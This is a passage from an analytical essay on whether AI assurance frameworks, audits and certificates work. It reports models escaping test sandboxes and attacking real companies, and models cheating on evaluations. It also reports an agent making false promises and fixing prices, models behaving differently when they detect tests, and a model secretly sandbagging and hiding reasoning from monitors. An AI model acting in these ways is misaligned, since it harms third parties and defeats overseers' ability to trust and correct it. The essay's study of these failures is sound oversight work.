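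Other audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets employers pool data with others that use the same tool, and several posted results that seemed to come from the same analysis. Where real data is scarce, auditors may use test data, and some generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit would tend to produce a good result however biased the tool was.

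### Enforcement by complaint

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

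The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had received very few complaints, as we would expect if most calls were misdirected and applicants couldn't tell whether the law covered them. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which performs these audits and could gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the review matches DLA Piper's.

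Enforcement may now be changing. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner with more money and staff. More fines would probably lead to more audits, but they would not show that hiring had become fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. To find out, they would need data on who gets hired, including at employers that post nothing.

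### Scoring companies on disclosure

Like New York's law, the Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to work through disclosure. Academic researchers use it to score the companies that build large AI models. Of the 100 indicators in the latest version, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern how people use it. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores.

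| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 was partly due to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which the researchers then published. On average, companies disclosed information that had not been public before on 16.6 indicators. This is good evidence that the Index changed what companies disclosed, because they prepared the information in response to the request.

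The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others stricter, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which came last with 14 points each. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it didn't. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only two, so the stricter indicators probably don't explain all of the larger declines.

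A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. On one indicator, a company earns a point for evaluating a model's risks before release and publishing the results, whether they are alarming or reassuring. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than the others, but companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

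Comparing the scores with incident counts would not show whether systems became safer either. The Index gives points for disclosing security incidents and misuse, so the most transparent companies could appear to have the most incidents.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, seem to offer a more direct measure of safety. But a model's score on one can improve just because the model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens:

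1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning.
2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the single weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. This captured about 71% of the variation between models.
3. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

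| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
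| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

General ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so the first three benchmarks were tied to capability at least as closely as an ordinary ability test is. In the last two rows, more capable models behaved worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics may track capability more closely than tests of how it tends to behave do, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

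Tests of calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy, show how the confusion can arise. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, so its score is 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores far better because it is right more often. In the study, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, while a measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 0.20.

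A gain that comes from capability can still reduce harm. A medical chatbot that makes fewer factual errors is safer for patients, whatever caused the improvement. But the gain can be wrongly credited to a framework, just as a certificate can be credited for the low number of breaches at firms that were already careful. If a framework lets a company choose its own metrics, as NIST's does, the company could choose TruthfulQA, train a larger model and present the higher score as the result of its safety programme. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability, which would make such claims easier to spot. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations could differ for current models.

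### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during security tests. These were failures in the testing itself, which many frameworks rely on as evidence of safety. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

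In each case, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) calls a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

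Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but in September it judged that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the target was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company's pre-release tests had not given warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution.

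This account is Anthropic's own, but it includes unflattering findings, and the company has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

### Whether a framework would have prevented the attacks

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. A requirement to check every connection before a test, with an assessor to confirm the check, might therefore have prevented them. The same requirement would probably not have stopped OpenAI's models, because their environment was isolated until they found a previously unknown flaw in it.

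Better isolation would have made no difference in another case. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Better isolation also doesn't make a model less willing to attack a real company, and that willingness might reappear wherever the model has an internet connection.

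Any certificate the developers held would be evidence for or against a framework only if it covered the test environments, including those a partner built, and its requirements dealt with internet access. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, concerns how a company manages AI, so an auditor could approve a sensible procedure for isolating tests without examining the misconfigured machines.

Even an auditor who examined test records might easily have missed the problem. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The auditor would have been more likely to find the fault, and much faster, by trying to reach the internet from inside each test environment.

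Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic also paused outside security tests of such models. These changes followed OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's own search, so they are better evidence for the value of reporting incidents than for the value of any list of properties.

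### Incident counts and framework adoption

Incidents alone don't show that a framework failed, because nobody knows how many would have happened without it. Counts of AI incidents, like counts of security breaches, also depend on who looks for them. Anthropic found the intrusions only after another developer's disclosure prompted it to search, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed them.

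The studies of New York's law and of the Transparency Index do not compare AI incident rates between companies that adopted a framework and companies that did not. The number of test runs would not be the main obstacle to such a comparison. At Anthropic's rate of six harmful runs in 141,006, a study would need about 1.1 million runs per group to detect a halving of that rate, based on the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. Anthropic's second search alone covered about 481 million transcripts, though not all of them were security tests.

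But runs at the same company are not independent. Four of the six harmful runs hit the same organisation in the same exercise, and a single misconfiguration can affect thousands of runs. So the comparison would in effect be between companies, and the latest Transparency Index scored only 13. If seven had adopted a framework and six had not, one badly configured test environment could determine the result.

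## Which lessons from security apply to AI

A finding from software security applies to AI only if its cause is present there too. Shops chose and paid the scanning companies that overlooked their security faults. AI developers also decide which outsiders may test their unreleased models, so the lesson about companies choosing their own testers applies easily. Other lessons are harder to apply because, unlike a payment terminal, an AI model may behave differently in testing than in use, and its developer may replace it every two weeks.

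### Hazards without an attacker

Security lists left out properties that later mattered, and lists for AI already have large gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared 136 provisions, in which tests of whether people can stop or override a system appeared four times, in two jurisdictions. Three of the four were in one framework from New South Wales.

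The security record might still be too pessimistic a guide to accidental faults, such as misreading CVs in an unusual layout, because no attacker steers them towards the gaps in a list. But a model working towards a goal can find a gap by itself. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model appeared to complete a difficult task but had exploited a weakness in the task or its surroundings. The same behaviour could harm a customer who gave the model real work.

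In another test, the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business and told it that its bank balance was the only measure of success. Anthropic reports that the model promised a customer a refund it didn't pay, and tried to fix prices with competitors. Nobody had attacked the model, but its instructions left out rules that a human manager would have taken for granted. The lesson about gaps therefore applies almost as strongly to AI agents as to security, and less strongly to simple tools such as the CV sorter.

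### Certificates for models that change every few weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). It was the company's fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks (杨, 2026, *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了*). A Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4 takes at least a year. At that pace, Google would release more than twenty further models before the evaluation finished.

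Risk can also change while the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can connect a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. It also warns that an audit of a company's best-known product may miss riskier versions, such as internal models with broader permissions.

A company could argue that assessors should examine how it develops and releases models, since successive models have much in common. Certificates would then stay current for longer, but, as with ISO 27001, a well-run organisation could still have a bad product. Relying on earlier assessments is also risky, and may explain why so many evaluations missed the EUCLEAK flaw.

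A better certificate would make a narrow claim about a named version. It might state, for example, that version 4.2, with web access and a particular set of filters, stayed within its authorised target in 1,000 runs of a specified exercise. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model, its tools or the filters. Brundage and colleagues similarly want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Developers would have to repeat the tests often, so most of the testing would need to be automated.

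A certificate may come too late even if it covers exactly the right version. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside the company developing the model.

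### Models that recognise a test

The laboratories that missed flaws in Infineon's chips at least examined chips that behaved normally during the evaluation. Evaluators of AI models can't always assume this, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models tested from each company, the newest scored highest.

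The AI Security Institute found a similar trend when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. The figures come from the system card, the safety report Anthropic publishes with a model.

| Model | Mentioned being tested | Picked the test from a pair of conversations | Recognised a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
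| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

The newest of the three was best at recognising tests but mentioned them least often. An evaluator who counted only mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Apollo also tested early versions of Opus 4.6 and found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the effects varied in size and direction between models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

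The result was much clearer for a recent model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered only one task, which peralice chose because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing, so it doesn't establish how often the effect occurs.

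Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 suggests that recognizing a test may often affect a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, but it may also behave worse if it treats its actions as having no real consequences, as Claude models did when they attacked real companies during tests.

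A product can pass a test by detecting it and changing its behaviour. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars cut their emissions when software detected a laboratory test. Inspectors can respond by measuring cars on the road, and AI evaluators can similarly monitor models in real use. But an engineer had to write Volkswagen's software, so investigators could find the code and hold someone responsible. A model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3, during ordinary training to improve its abilities, began to reason about how it would be graded.

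Access to a model's internals could help evaluators. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. An evaluator who can only send questions and read the answers can't do this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) also argues for access to internals in tests of deception.

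### Testing evaluators with planted faults

We can measure how often evaluators miss faults by planting some, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their online shop. A trusted organisation could train versions of a model with hidden faults, mix them with sound versions, and put them through an evaluator's normal process. Researchers already know how to make such models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites several studies of models with deliberately hidden objectives or knowledge.

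Suppose an evaluator finds 24 of 30 planted faults. The estimated detection rate, p, is 80%, but 30 faults leave a lot of uncertainty. For n faults, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% range of:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

If an evaluator finds 24 of 30 faults, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 63% to 90%. If it finds 96 of 120, the interval narrows to between 72% and 86%. Small tests are also a poor way to rank evaluators. If a competitor found 18 of a different set of 30 faults, the gap could still be due to chance, because two equally good evaluators would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time.

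The sound versions are necessary because an evaluator who declared every model faulty would find all 30 faults. They also make it possible to calculate how much a clean report lowers the chance of a fault. Suppose one model in five has a serious hidden fault and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator detects 80% of faults, a clean report lowers the chance from 20% to about 5% (0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.048). If the evaluator detects 63%, the bottom of the range, a clean report lowers it only to about 8%.

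These figures hold only if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and real faults may be harder to find. Whoever plants a fault has to think of it first, and an evaluator with similar training may think of it too. The planter also has to confirm that the fault works, so planted faults tend to appear reliably rather than once in a million conversations. Training a model to have one specific fault may also leave clearer traces inside it than months of ordinary training would. If the evaluator found only 30% of real faults, a clean report would lower the chance of a fault only from 20% to 15%.

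Planted faults could also be harder to find, because the planter can hide them deliberately. The detection rate is therefore best treated as a score on a particular set of faults. A low score is more informative than a high one, because an evaluator who misses most of the faults that specialists know how to make is unlikely to do well on ones that nobody has thought of. Regulators could make the test more realistic by including older models with real faults that their developers found later and have not yet published.

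### Four assurance levels for AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for outside assessment of AI developers. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, had just founded AVERI, a nonprofit that advocates such audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and its cost figures are rough estimates.

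| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from outside, plus a few internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
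| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and premises, with unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 achievable now and recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both.

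Like the levels of Common Criteria, AALs measure how much confidence an examination supports, not how safe the product is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards were very poor. Buyers often mistook earlier ratings for measures of safety, and a company could easily mislead them again by advertising an "AAL-2 audit" without disclosing its conclusions.

A higher Common Criteria level requires more evidence for the same claims about the same product, and the vendor can write those claims itself. A higher AAL also widens the examination from one system to the whole company, and auditors compare the company with regulations and good practice as well as with its own claims. This avoids certifying a strong component of a weak system. But because the AAL combines depth and breadth in a single number, a very thorough examination of one model has no obvious place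 on the scale.

AALs also deal explicitly with dishonesty. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for its practices, so this lowest level resembles an attestation. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-4, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

Products at Common Criteria's higher levels had somewhat milder known flaws but no fewer of them, which is a reason to be cautious about higher AALs. A defender of AALs could argue that Common Criteria's upper levels demanded more documents, whereas AAL-2 adds adversarial testing and interviews. That is a sensible reason to expect better results, and it could be tested by planting faults for AAL-1 and AAL-2 teams to find. If the AAL-2 teams found no more faults than the AAL-1 teams, the extra money would be hard to justify.

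Several of the plan's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or certify products, such as METR, Apollo and UL Solutions, and might benefit if audits became compulsory. The paper states that contributors other than Brundage do not necessarily endorse all of it.

### Evaluators who depend on the company

An evaluator with more access depends more on the company's staff. This dependence became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that the company had told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its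 short-term interests, and their joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reason to control information about unreleased models, since a leak could help attackers. But whichever account is true, other employees may become more guarded with evaluators, and AAL-2 relies on frank interviews.

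Brundage and colleagues describe such pressure in aviation, where Boeing employees certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. To protect evaluators from this pressure, the plan for AI auditing would require them to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them.

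Published reports would help outsiders judge an evaluator's independence. For example, in their note on Opus 4.6, Apollo Research and Anthropic warn readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment, which a pass mark could not have conveyed. In November, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

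Companies may object that detailed reports would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to directors and, in some cases, regulators. The company should also have to commit to publication before it sees the results. Otherwise it could withhold the report, as some New York employers did.

### Repairing a model

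Hospitals and shops had to comply with security standards while using software that other companies wrote. AI developers, like Microsoft with Windows, have more power to change what an assessor criticises. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

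A model that does better on a test may have changed substantively, but developers can also train a model to pass a particular test. The State Department's staff fixed the problems that their scoring system measured, and developers have the same incentive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that a model's recognition of tests limits what the results can show. Even zero failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

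Repairs can also have wider side effects in AI. A programmer usually fixes a buffer overflow by changing a few lines, but retraining can change a model's behaviour in many situations at once, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Astra respected limits better than its predecessor, but it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors rely on. When instructed in tests to underperform secretly, it could do so without being caught. A framework that rewarded only better respect for limits would have missed the change in Astra's written reasoning.

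### Learning from a handful of developers

Too few companies build the most advanced models for the usual comparison between certified and uncertified firms. Comparing models instead avoids part of this problem. OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, and a monitor flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often. But if the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, some of the difference may be because Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in that reasoning. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of a framework, since OpenAI changed many things between the two models.

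With so few companies, researchers will have to learn more from each incident. A public register of incidents could identify each model version by the same number as the register of certificates. This would avoid the guesswork that Janovsky and colleagues needed to match Common Criteria certificates to known flaws.

Suppose a certified model deletes a customer's files. Investigators would check whether the certificate covered that version of the model and the tool that deleted the files. If it did, they would check whether the requirements prohibited such deletions, and whether the fault was present when the evaluator examined the model. Depending on the answers, the remedy might be a wider scope, a new requirement or a better evaluator. Ten well-investigated incidents could improve a framework considerably, even though they would be far too few to estimate its overall effect.

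The register would be misleading if only certified companies had to report, because they would appear to have the most incidents. Developers might also hide failures that could make them lose a certificate. Requiring all developers to report, as airlines must for accidents and major incidents, would address the first problem and reduce the second. Protecting staff who report failures would also help.

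### The case for an imperfect list now

Some supporters of AI frameworks think waiting for better evidence would be a mistake. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, because it relies heavily on what the company says. They still recommend it as a starting point because it provides meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment alone. Self-assessment is the realistic alternative in many places. Of the 136 provisions in the comparison of twenty jurisdictions, 90 provided for it and only 30 allowed for assessment by an independent third party.

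Evaluating a new standard for safety-critical software might take ten years, and developers would replace today's models many times in that period. A government that waited for the results would meanwhile have neither the standard's protection nor any experience of how companies respond to it. Cyber Essentials shows that a short, incomplete list can cover most of the common flaws it is meant to address, although nobody has shown how much certification itself reduces losses.

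The main danger is that a weak certificate could do more harm than none. People trusted apps certified by ioXt and websites certified by TRUSTe more than they should have. The Orange Book also diverted years of work towards controls that few customers wanted. These cases give good reason to reject a broad label such as "trustworthy AI", but much less reason to reject a specific check. Checking whether a test environment is offline, for example, takes very little effort.

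Supporters of early action have the better argument when a measure is cheap, its claim is narrow and it doesn't depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends some such measures, including keeping models' reasoning readable and strengthening safeguards after release. The argument is weaker for expensive documents that auditors can check only against other documents.

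Early lists would also need a way to drop requirements, given the problem Herley identified. Regulators could let each requirement expire after perhaps two years unless planted-fault tests, incident investigations or experience in use gave them a reason to renew it.
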